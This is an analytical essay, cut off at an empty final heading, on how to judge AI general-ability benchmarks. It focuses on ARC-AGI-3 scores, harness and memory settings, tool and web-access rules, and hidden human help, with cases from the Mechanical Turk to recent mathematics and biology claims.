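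In May 2026, ARC Prize reviewed 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 0.5%, and described their mistakes in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models often noticed what a key did but couldn't use that to form a theory of the game. In the game cd82, Opus had seen the container turn by its fourth move and the paint by its sixth, but it never worked out that it should turn the container and then dip it.

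Models also mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong, and wasted moves following rules that didn't apply. Winning a level could also mislead them. Opus finished the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects, but Opus kept clicking on targets to fill them.

Astra instead kept notes in a compact notation that it made up as it played, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and its plans. In the harness that preserved its reasoning, it used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could solve the games.

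If a system finishes an unfamiliar game in about as many moves as people do, that is good evidence that it learned during the test. A system that had to discover every rule by trial and error would use far more moves than people, and one that relied on a stored list of moves would fail on a game its developers had never seen.

Preparation could still have helped a lot. Developers have had the 25 public games since March, and ARC Prize published all 342 human attempts at them, move by move. The private games would still be new to a model trained on similar ones, but it would already have learned to test each key, look for a goal and expect the next level to add something. People who have played video games know this too, though few have practised on thousands of games in exactly this format.

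The 2026 contest showed how much developers can gain by building for the format. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built around an open-source model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which runs on one graphics card without internet access. The system tests its guesses with short bursts of moves and keeps files of rules it has confirmed, guesses it has ruled out and scripts it can reuse. Its best entry scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, tested as an ordinary model without such preparation, scored at most 5.8% on the official list. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

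Other models' scores are evidence against the simplest version of the claim that preparation explains high scores. Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 2.8% in October, a week after the larger Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4%. If tricks for this kind of game were enough to beat the benchmark, Anthropic could presumably have taught them to both models. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2's static puzzles but only 2.6% on the games. The games evidently require some ability that the static puzzles don't, and so far mainly the largest models have it.

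Without access to the training data, nobody outside the companies can say how much of the rise came from preparation. A good way to find out is to test the same models on new games in a different format, for example with sound, a moving camera or a second player. Scores should fall sharply if a model had mainly learned the format, but not if it had become better at learning. In one encouraging example from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and the model could have read a lot about the original.

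### What ARC Prize makes of the result

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that the games in its test have a tightly limited format, fixed rules and definite goals. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and a level is either finished or not. Most problems outside games are messier. Someone who wants to improve a school, for example, has to decide what would count as an improvement and may wait years to find out whether their changes worked.

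This caution is reasonable, and ARC Prize had said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. But when it published the human results, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Like Burnell and colleagues, then, ARC Prize treats failing the test as conclusive, but not passing it.

ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. No model has done so yet, and the best score there is 81.2%. This requirement may be unfair, because the average tester would probably score well under 81% too, and people don't lose their private thoughts after every move.

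Counting only moves leaves out how much money and computation a player uses. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. A model can use enormous amounts of computation to work out the consequences of a move without lowering its ARC-AGI-3 score. ARC Prize accepted this when it chose to combine time, computation and risk into a single count of actions. The count still measures how much experience a player needs, which matters most for Chollet's definition, but it doesn't show that the machine learns as cheaply as a person.

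ARC Prize is working on a fourth version, ARC-AGI-4. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release it in the first quarter of 2027 and to aim it at the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. These tasks will be harder to mark, because if the designer already knows the right answer, the idea isn't new. ARC Prize has also said it is considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves.

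### Sampling the games people play

ARC Prize's designers invented games unlike any that existed. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) instead propose sampling from all the games that people make for one another. They call this space the "Multiverse of Human Games" and include games that nobody has invented yet. They argue that people have always used games to practise skills they need, from planning to dealing with rivals, so a system that could learn any human game as well as a person would have most of the abilities that matter.

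To build a first version of the test, Ying and colleagues started with 7,500 games from Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam. They narrowed these to 100 popular, well-reviewed games that let a player make progress within a few minutes and didn't require much special knowledge, which ruled out games like poker. A language model then wrote a simplified copy of each game, a program tested it for faults, and a person played it and asked for changes. The process took about half an hour per game, so the testers can replace old games quickly. They published 10% of the games and kept the rest private.

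Ying and colleagues recruited 106 people online, and each person played ten of the games for two minutes per game. They then tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Because the models were too slow to play in real time, the software paused the game every second while the model chose its next moves. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. On 30–40% of the games, models scored less than 1% of the human median. They did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out how an unfamiliar world behaves.

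Newer models would probably do much better. The same generation of models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and their successors have now almost finished it. Part of the gap may also have come from the set-up, since a model had to choose a full second of moves in advance while a person could react at any moment.

The sample of games is narrower than the theory behind the test. Two-minute games can't test whether a player improves over weeks, and the filters removed most games that depend on specialist knowledge. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the first version covers only casual digital games. The games are also fairly familiar. They are copies of some of the most popular games in the world, and the model gets a description of each before it plays, so the test measures a mixture of learning and existing skill.

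Ying and colleagues combine scores in a way that could produce a false pass. They set the median person's score in each game to 100, limit every score to between 1 and 10,000, and take the geometric mean. A system that scores a hundred times as much as the median person in half the games and nothing in the other half would get an overall score of √(10,000 × 1), or 100, the same as the median person's. This could happen in games where a fast, tireless player can keep collecting points. ARC-AGI-3 avoids the problem because a system can't earn much more than full marks on any level.

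If a method of making games is easy to repeat, developers could also use it to produce endless practice material. Test designers could counter this by sampling from a much wider range of games, including board games, sports simulations and games that take months, until practising for the test was hardly different from learning to play any game.

### The Gardner test

Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* proposes a test named after Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematical games for the magazine. The testers reveal the rules of a strategy game, in ordinary English, only when the game begins. The system must then play without human help. Examples include reverse tic-tac-toe, in which the first player to make three in a row loses, and versions played on a cube.

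The proposal builds on general game playing, a type of contest developed largely by Michael Genesereth of Stanford University. Programs receive the rules of a new game in a formal mathematical language and play against one another. Because the game is new, they can't prepare as AlphaZero did when it became superhuman at chess, Go and shogi by playing enormous numbers of games against itself. AlphaZero needed the rules before its training began, so it couldn't have trained for a game announced on the day.

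In a Gardner test, the player is given the rules and has to understand them and work out a good strategy, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 the player has to discover the rules. The games in a Gardner test therefore have to be new to the system. Many of Gardner's games are decades old and have published solutions. In reverse tic-tac-toe, for example, the first player can always avoid losing by taking the centre and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the opposite side of the board. A model could reproduce this strategy without working it out. Testers would do better to use games invented after the developers had finished the system.

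A fairly narrow system might pass even if the games are new. A developer could use a language model to translate the English rules into the formal language, then feed the translation to an existing general game-playing program. This combination could play a wide variety of board games, which is a real kind of generality, but it couldn't learn to cook or negotiate a contract. The proposal also doesn't specify how well a system must play or how many games it must try.

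This test is much stricter about the rules, because a single mistake means failure. The aim is to encourage systems that people can trust to follow rules in finance or national security. But as a test of general intelligence, it would wrongly fail some systems, since even strong chess players occasionally make illegal moves. A system that makes a legal move 99.9% of the time has only a 55% chance of getting through 600 moves (20 games of 30 moves each) without an error. Testers could instead count illegal moves and compare the total with that of people who had just read the same rules.

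## Tools and the software around the model

A language model joined to a game-playing program might pass a Gardner test that neither could pass alone. Before testers can say what such a pass means, they have to decide what is taking the test. There are three main possibilities:

- The model alone, with just enough software to show it each task and pass on its reply.
- The product, which is the model plus the software that its maker supplies to all customers for all kinds of work. ChatGPT, for example, keeps a record of the conversation and summarises it when it gets too long.
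- An assembled system, which is a model plus software that somebody built or adjusted for this particular test.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses separate labels for results from models in a minimal harness, models that use their makers' own memory features, and systems that contestants built for the ARC Prize.

It is hard to separate a model from the software around it. Testers usually reach a commercial model through an API, a connection that lets other software send it requests, and *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the model may use tools on the company's side of that connection, where testers can't see them. Methods that start in outside software can also become part of a model. Outside researchers first got GPT-3 to reason step by step by wrapping it in their own software, and OpenAI later built step-by-step reasoning into a model called o1.

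### Calculators, notebooks, code and strategy guides

Whether a tool spoils a test depends mostly on who did the work that the tool contributes, and when they did it.

A calculator has a skill that engineers built in advance. It would do all the work in a test of long division, but it does only a small part in a physics exam, where human candidates usually have one too. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and machines the same tools. This settles most such cases, unless the tool supplies the skill being tested.

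A notebook that starts blank contains only what the system writes in it. But if it starts with notes from an earlier attempt at the same game, the score no longer measures how the system copes with something new. Notes from other games are harder to judge. On this point, ARC Prize's rules are stricter for models than for people. Its standard harness carries a model's notes only through a single game, while its human testers played about nine games in a session and could learn from each one.

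Code that the model writes during the test is a better sign of generality than code its developers wrote beforehand. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model run its own programs. In a maze game called tu93, Astra started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for predicting where patrolling guards would go. Nobody gave Astra these programs, so they reflect its own ability. But a program can try thousands of moves in a simulated copy of a game without affecting the score, which counts only moves in the real game. The human testers had no scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and keeps them separate from its comparison with people.

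It is less clear who deserves the credit when people design the process by which a system improves itself. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) describes software that starts with very little information about a game, without even a key to the colours, and improves itself as it plays. It scored 20.5% on the public games for $774, at a time when the best official score for a model was 1.5%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where most scores are self-reported, also lists a system with nine skills extracted from competition logs, which scored 12.3%. Those skills were prepared beforehand, whereas Karten's system had to learn during the game.

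A strategy guide written by a person is human help, even if the person leaves before the test starts. A guide can also come from another model. The software company Agno reports in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.4% on the public games by learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. An agent running on GPT-5.6 had won every level of those games. The score may be a fair result for the two models together, but it is weak evidence of how Gemini 3.7 Flash would do in a game that GPT-5.6 had never played.

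### Why ARC Prize first refused harnesses

When ARC Prize launched its unfamiliar games in March 2026, it based official scores on models running without tools or special software. *ARC-AGI-3* treats a purpose-built harness as a source of domain-specific overfitting, because people can build much of their own intelligence into it through detailed instructions or even the choice of tools. People at ARC Prize's test centre were given no briefing, strategies or tools, so the models shouldn't get them either. ARC Prize also held that a future AGI wouldn't need "task-specific external handholding" to approach something new.

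ARC Prize had tested this concern before the launch. It hired researchers to build general harnesses around three of the public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. Results varied widely from game to game. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

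The low official scores can't be explained by the model being unable to read the grids or send its moves properly, because such a model could never have scored 97.1%. ARC Prize also concluded that engineered harnesses don't carry over from games their builders have seen to games they haven't, but its example is weak support for this. Neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with, so the harness apparently worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on another. The experiment does show that a harness can raise a model's score on a single game from zero to almost full marks, so a few well-chosen games can make a system look far more general than it is.

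### Two settings that nearly tripled a score

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official games, although it had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI looked through the attempts and found that the official software was discarding much of the model's memory.

The software deleted the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model could see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the plans behind them. It had to work out the game again every turn. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells (64 × 64), so the model could see at most 42 past screens. The sixth level of vc33 takes about 50 moves, so the software could drop the start of the level before the model finished it.

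OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarised the older parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official list.

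Neither setting contains any information about the games, so this is good evidence that the official score had understated what the model could do. It is weaker evidence about how GPT-5.6 Sol compared with its rivals. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but Opus 5's score came from the official test, which uses private games and a different set-up. It was also disputed whether ARC Prize had reached OpenAI's model through an older type of connection, without features that Anthropic's already had. If so, the apparently neutral software put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

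Chollet replied for ARC Prize and revised what it allowed. Harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were still banned. General settings were allowed if they had not been developed for ARC-AGI-3 and were available to every customer. Chollet conceded that different companies would then run under different settings, but thought this acceptable as long as ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost.

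### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize put this into practice when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September. It ran the model in its standard harness, which keeps only the model's own notes, and in a "Provider Adapter" harness, which adds OpenAI's retained reasoning and compaction. It repeated both tests at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers:

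| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's harness | Approximate cost, standard | Approximate cost, provider's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

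The provider's harness scored higher and cost less in every row, so it is unlikely that OpenAI's features raised the score simply by using more computing. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same effort level, the provider's used 49% fewer tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write.

The most surprising result is in the bottom row, where the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning switched off. There should have been little or no private reasoning to preserve in that case, so most or all of the gain presumably came from keeping a better record of the game. Each score comes from one run, so small differences between rows may be chance, but chance can't explain a gap of about 60 points.

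News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and that The Next Web, which published the article, had made the same comparison. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's 7.8%.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score, and the gap between them varies by model. According to Faisal's figures, the choice of harness changes the score of Google's Gemini 4 Argon by about 48 percentage points and that of GPT-6.2 Astra by 30. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard harness, at 81.2%.

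### Perfect scores on the public games

By the time ARC Prize tested Astra, developers had reported scores of 99% or 100% on the 25 public games for several assembled systems. NVIDIA (2026) got a perfect score by running Claude Opus 5 inside an agent system called AVO. AVO keeps a lasting memory, writes and runs code, and includes a supervisor program that steps in when progress stalls.

AVO has a better claim to generality than most of these systems, because NVIDIA first used it to speed up programs that run on its graphics chips. NVIDIA says it kept the same agent for ARC-AGI-3 and changed only how the agent's work is evaluated and the tools that connect it to the task. An examiner would want to inspect those tools, because they could contain knowledge of the games.

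NVIDIA presents the result as a rise from 30% to 100%. But the 30% appears to be Opus 5's official score on the private games, so the two scores come from different games as well as different harnesses.

Results on public games are weaker evidence than results on private ones because the builders of a system can study the games and adjust the system until it succeeds. They can also use the scores to decide which games to rerun. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model to rerun every game on which their system had scored below 80, and kept the better score. They disclosed this rule, but it depends on access to the scores, which a private test wouldn't allow.

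A public score is also hard to convert into a private one. *ARC-AGI-3*, published in April, describes the public games as materially easier than the private ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games. But in its current testing policy, ARC Prize describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones used for official scores. Until ARC Prize explains the discrepancy, a public score is hard to interpret even if the builders were scrupulous.

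Assembled systems can do well even on hidden games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's 2026 contest on the games with a score of 72.56%. Contestants had limited computing and no internet access, so this score is stronger evidence of ability than a self-reported 100%.

### Is memory a form of help?

ARC Prize and OpenAI can agree that a system shouldn't need help made for the task. A harness that explains the games does part of the model's work, and its builders may have to redo that work for the next test. The two still disagree about the standard harness. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to beat the games using it, while OpenAI thinks it is a better test to run a model with the memory features it was trained to use.

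One argument for ARC Prize's view is that the standard harness already lets a model keep notes. The model is told in its prompt that its entire reply will carry over to the next turn, so a resourceful model could write down its theory of the game, its plans and anything it had ruled out. People need this skill too, such as when a nurse ending a shift decides what the next nurse needs to know. Fable's 81.2% shows that a model can do most of the test this way.

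OpenAI replies that the set-up takes away memory the model normally has. If a drug temporarily gave healthy people Henry Molaison's amnesia, they would probably do badly at ARC-AGI-3, but nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. The prompt that ARC Prize published in April also contained no warning that the model's private reasoning would disappear or that the software would drop old messages. A person who noticed the problem could start taking better notes, but a model that loses its reasoning may have to detect the problem again every turn.

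OpenAI has the better argument if the question is whether the whole system is general. Its memory features hold only what happened during the game and how the model interpreted it, so removing them is likely to cause a false failure. The standard score is still useful for measuring how well a model performs without those features and for comparing models through the same interface.

The weakness in OpenAI's position is that outsiders can't read the reasoning its software preserves, so they have to trust that nothing else is in there, such as advice about the benchmark. Chollet's condition that every customer must have access to the same settings lets other people try them on unrelated tasks, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

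### Web access

Web access needs stricter rules than other tools because a system may find the answers online during the test. New questions prevent a model from memorising the answers in training, but it can still look up answers posted since. If a model can solve 40% of a benchmark by itself and finds the answers to a random half of the questions online, it will score 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.4), or 70%. Even if the exact answers aren't online, the model may find a solution to a nearly identical problem or a discussion of how to beat the benchmark.

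A search can also reveal the test to outsiders, since the query may contain the text of a private task. ARC Prize keeps web search off for this reason, and requires the companies whose models it tests to agree not to retain any data. A system with internet access could also ask a person or another AI system for help. And because websites change, nobody can repeat the test under exactly the same conditions.

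A complete ban avoids these problems but causes false failures. Much office work consists of looking things up, and a system that is good at research can't show it without something to search. Testers have several ways to allow some access:

- They can provide a saved copy of part of the web from before anyone wrote the questions. This works for historical research, for example, but not for booking a flight.
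- They can allow live access, record every search and page, and throw out any task for which the system opened a page containing the answer. Somebody then has to check the records, which may run to thousands of pages for a long task.
- They can set tasks whose answers nobody could have posted, such as finding the errors in a set of accounts that the testers made up that morning. The web can still supply tax rules and accounting methods, as it would for a human accountant.

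Making up tasks is usually the best option for a test of general ability, because it lets the system do normal research without giving away the result. It is also the most work, and the testers must keep the answers off any computer the system can reach.

### Rules for tools and harnesses

The people running a test should finalize the harness before anyone opens the tasks. If they change it after seeing a failure, they may be putting the solution into the software. A strict version of this rule would also stop them from correcting honest mistakes, such as the deleted reasoning in ARC Prize's first set-up. But they can correct such a mistake if they then rerun the whole test, preferably with fresh tasks, and publish both sets of results.

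They should also use the same harness for unrelated tests, including the same arrangement of agents. Frieder's contest system uses the same model and general coding software for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, but a person chose a different arrangement to suit each test. For the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, several agents write programs independently and another component revises their answers. For the games in ARC-AGI-3, each agent tests its guesses with short bursts of moves. A general system would have to choose the arrangement itself, or do well enough with one arrangement for both. Developers could evade the rule by building many specialised arrangements and a dispatcher that picks between them, so at least one of the tests should be a surprise.

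ARC Prize relies partly on market pressure to discourage companies from tailoring their models to one benchmark. Its policy is to test commercial models from companies that earn more than $10 million a month, because these companies have to serve customers with varied needs. This is a reasonable safeguard, but it excludes small developers, and a large company can serve its customers well and still tailor its model to the benchmark.

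The published result should name every tool the system had. ARC Prize leaves tools off unless a test's settings file turns them on, and it publishes those files. It can't do this for tools that run on the AI company's servers, so the company has to declare them.

Cost matters because a harness can raise a score by making many more attempts. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that Poetiq's harness, which used Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2 at $30 a task. The best commercial model without such a harness, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 a task. Poetiq's system solved about 1.4 times as many tasks at nearly 14 times the cost per task. Both scores are real, but a company choosing between the two systems would also need to consider the cost.

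ARC Prize reports retail prices, which anyone can check. Its policy limits a run to $10,000, although all twelve of Astra's runs cost more. A limit on running costs does not cover the work that went into building a system, and Frieder credits the contest system's score to many separate choices about design and training.

Finally, testers should score the system with and without its harness. If both scores are high, the harness hardly matters. If only the score with the harness is high, testers still have to find out whether the harness solved the tasks or the model just couldn't function properly without it. They can try a much weaker model in the same harness. If it also scores well, as Gemini 3.7 Flash did with the manuals, the software probably contains most of the solution. If the weaker model fails, the stronger one must be contributing something the harness can't supply. Testers should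 then repeat the comparison on tasks the harness's builders have never seen.

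## Hidden human help

The most powerful help a developer could hide in a harness is a person, who could pass any test of human-level ability because testers design such tests so that people can pass them. Fresh questions and hostile judges don't prevent this, and in a Turing test the hidden person wouldn't even have to pretend to be human. Every test of general ability therefore needs a sealed boundary around the system, so that during the test only tasks go in and only answers come out.

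### Five kinds of help

Most human help is less blatant than a hidden operator. From the most to the least direct, a person can:

- answer the questions live while the system appears to be working
- choose the best of several answers, or edit one before submitting it
- read the question and give the system a hint, such as a method to try
- write a strategy for this kind of task into the harness before the test
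- write books, code or proofs that later become training data.

An expert who chooses among a system's answers can greatly raise its score. If the system has a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and an expert submits the best of 20 attempts, it will succeed 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of the time. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* describes models that make this choice themselves: they generate several solutions, grade them and submit the strongest. That is a fair part of the test, because recognising a good answer is part of the ability being tested. When an expert chooses instead, the expert deserves some of the credit.

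Proposed rules mostly distinguish between help people give before anybody opens the tasks and help they give afterwards. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) required each system to take in ten mathematics problems and solve them in one shot, with no further interaction. Anything a person does to the system, its inputs or its outputs after the tasks are open counts as an intervention. The timing matters because somebody who has seen the tasks can simply solve them, while somebody who hasn't can only give help that applies to many tasks, much as a teacher does.

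This line allows developers to write a strategy into the harness in advance, so ARC Prize needed a separate rule against harnesses made for its games. Nobody proposes to ban training on human work. People also learn from other people's work, and a language model trained without it would know nothing.

A ban on all human contact would make some capable systems fail tests like Hawkins's office job, where the system may need to ask a manager about conflicting rules. The testers can play the manager, using facts they wrote down beforehand, so the developer's staff have no reason to talk to the system.

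### The Turk and Deep Blue

In 1770 the inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen showed the court in Vienna a wooden figure in Turkish dress that played chess on top of a cabinet. Before each game, Kempelen opened the cabinet's doors to reveal the clockwork. A strong chess player was hiding inside on a sliding seat and moved out of sight as each door opened. The player followed the moves by watching magnets under the board and worked the figure's arm with levers. Spectators did look inside, but Kempelen decided which doors to open and when.

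The Turk performed on and off for more than eighty years. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that it must contain a person. One of his reasons, that a true machine would win every game, was bad. But he also had a good one, which was that the Turk stopped performing when the owner's assistant, William Schlumberger, fell ill in Richmond.

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue played a match against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In the second game, it passed up a chance to win pawns and played a quiet move that strengthened its position. Kasparov thought no computer would do this, and hinted that a strong human player had stepped in. He asked for the machine's logs, which IBM refused to provide at the time but later put online.

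The logs list moves that the program considered and the score it gave each one. For the disputed move, they show the score of the tempting alternative falling as the program searched deeper, which explains how a machine could have chosen the quiet move. The logs couldn't rule out tampering, because IBM had produced them. Nobody could rerun the position on the same machine, because IBM had dismantled it. Even a rerun might have been inconclusive, since Deep Blue searched on many processors at once and small differences in timing could change its choice.

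The rules also let IBM's team, which included grandmasters, adjust the program between games. A log of the moves considered during a game doesn't show how much those adjustments contributed. Modern chess programs did more than the logs to settle the matter. Kasparov later studied the games with them and said that he had changed his mind and had more respect for the Deep Blue team.

### Nate

The shopping app Nate claimed that its AI could complete purchases on any online shop. In April 2025, US authorities charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with misleading investors, who had put in about $42 million, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and SEC send warning on “AI washing”* (2025). Prosecutors alleged that hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines had secretly made the purchases by hand. Inside Retail's *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead of AI* reports that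 the indictment put the app's true automation rate at "effectively zero".

Court documents quoted by Combs (2025) also describe workers in Romania, and bots that completed some orders. This mixture is harder to detect than an entirely human system, because an investor who asks for a demonstration may see real automation. Saniger allegedly told people the automation data was a trade secret, according to GMA Network. Customers couldn't tell the difference, since their orders arrived either way.

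Combs reports that Saniger came under scrutiny after a natural disaster struck the Philippines. Trouble that affects people but shouldn't affect a machine is a useful clue to hidden human help, as with Schlumberger's illness.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which was enough for a gold medal. According to Scientific American, the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisers could not validate the methods, including "whether there was any human involvement". They also couldn't confirm how much computing the companies had used or whether anyone could reproduce the results.

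OpenAI said it followed the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. Google DeepMind said it gave its model general hints on how to approach Olympiad problems. These hints supplied a strategy in advance, as a coach might for a student.

There was little doubt that the published proofs were correct, because mathematicians could check them line by line. But readers can't tell from a correct proof who thought of it. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, by one of the people who help mark the contest, says the companies had not posted their prompts, as far as the coordinator knew. It also mentions people who solved some of the problems with an ordinary version of Gemini, giving it hints such as "Let's proceed by induction".

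The value of a hint like that is hard to judge. Induction is a standard method of proof, and a system that tried the ten most common methods in turn would soon reach it. On another problem, though, choosing the method may be the only difficult step. Testers can check how much the hint mattered by running the system again without it, or by having software suggest every common method on every problem. If the system still succeeds, the person contributed little.

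### First Proof

Olympiad problems are meant for school students, and the organisers' solutions exist before the contest. *First Proof* (2026) set out to test whether AI could answer research questions "on their own, without an expert in the loop". In February 2026 a group of mathematicians posted ten questions that had come up in their research. They had never published their answers, so they posted them in encrypted form and released the solutions a week later.

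This protected well against memorised answers but not against human help, because the entrants ran their own systems. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the models together solved at least six of the ten problems, and that it was sometimes hard to tell how much mathematicians had guided them.

The entrants reported different amounts of human help. Google DeepMind said its system, Aletheia, had worked without human intervention. OpenAI said its staff had given the model no mathematical ideas of their own, but had asked it to expand some proofs after experts commented on them. The staff had also passed text between the model and ChatGPT, and had chosen the best of several attempts on some problems. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not a properly controlled test. OpenAI's disclosures made the result easier to interpret because readers could see that it involved selection and some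 prompting by experts.

For the second round, the organisers ran every test themselves. They accepted ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from university teams, and gave each system a fresh rented computer and a 24-hour limit. Each system had to log every model input and output, including the models' reasoning. The people who contributed problems agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September. Abouzaid and colleagues describe the systems' autonomy as "Not verified" in the first round and "Near-guaranteed" in the second.

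The organisers couldn't completely rule out human help, because the systems needed outgoing internet connections to reach models on the companies' servers, where the organisers couldn't watch what happened. A company employee could in principle have intervened, although nothing suggests that anyone did.

Seven of the ten problems received at least one acceptable solution. One of them, Problem 2, shows how much a system can rely on published human work. Its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had already solved a closely related problem about paper Möbius bands. He estimated that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting that proof, and several solutions copied Schwartz's terms and labels without citing the paper. Using the published proof broke no rule about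 human contact. The solutions are evidence that the systems can recognise and adapt a relevant proof, which is useful, but not that they could have found the central idea.

In June the organisers also announced an informal round that anyone could enter. They asked entrants for a complete transcript and a record of the resources used, but did not plan to verify either. They scheduled a third formal batch for August to October.

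### A CRISPR-like enzyme system

A scientific discovery doesn't start from a set of exam questions, so it is less clear when the task begins. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude, "with only high-level direction from our scientists", had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, beside a long row of repeated DNA. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, which scientists use to edit genes. Nobody yet knows what the new system does.

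About 950 Claude agents searched for 21 hours, collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, narrowed them to 3,500 candidates and wrote reports on 20 of those, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). Anthropic says its scientists contributed only the first prompt and the laboratory work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) points out that the company's technical report is more precise. The search ran "without human intervention", but afterwards "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

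Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist in Copenhagen, says that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years and had shared unpublished work with Claude. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking that work. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on much more human direction and prior knowledge than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin notes that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and says AI systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts". Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them.

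Anthropic's best evidence against hidden human help concerns the moment of discovery. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the session transcripts show Claude reading the raw DNA and recognising the unusual repeats. If so, Claude didn't need a person to point them out.

But people could have helped before and after that moment. Yoon and colleagues chose to search among reverse transcriptases, which are already the basis of several biological tools and often sit next to partner proteins and RNA in bacteria. An expert would know to look there. People also received the 20 reports and decided what to do with them. Both sides may therefore be largely right, because an agent could have spotted the repeats by itself while searching where experts had chosen to look.

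The authors' seniority is not evidence that they intervened. Mestre's work is unpublished, so outsiders can't compare the two findings. A fuller account of Anthropic's search would include the exact prompt, all 20 reports and any earlier searches. Earlier searches matter because a team that tries ten prompts learns which one works and uses that knowledge to write the next one.

### Keeping people out

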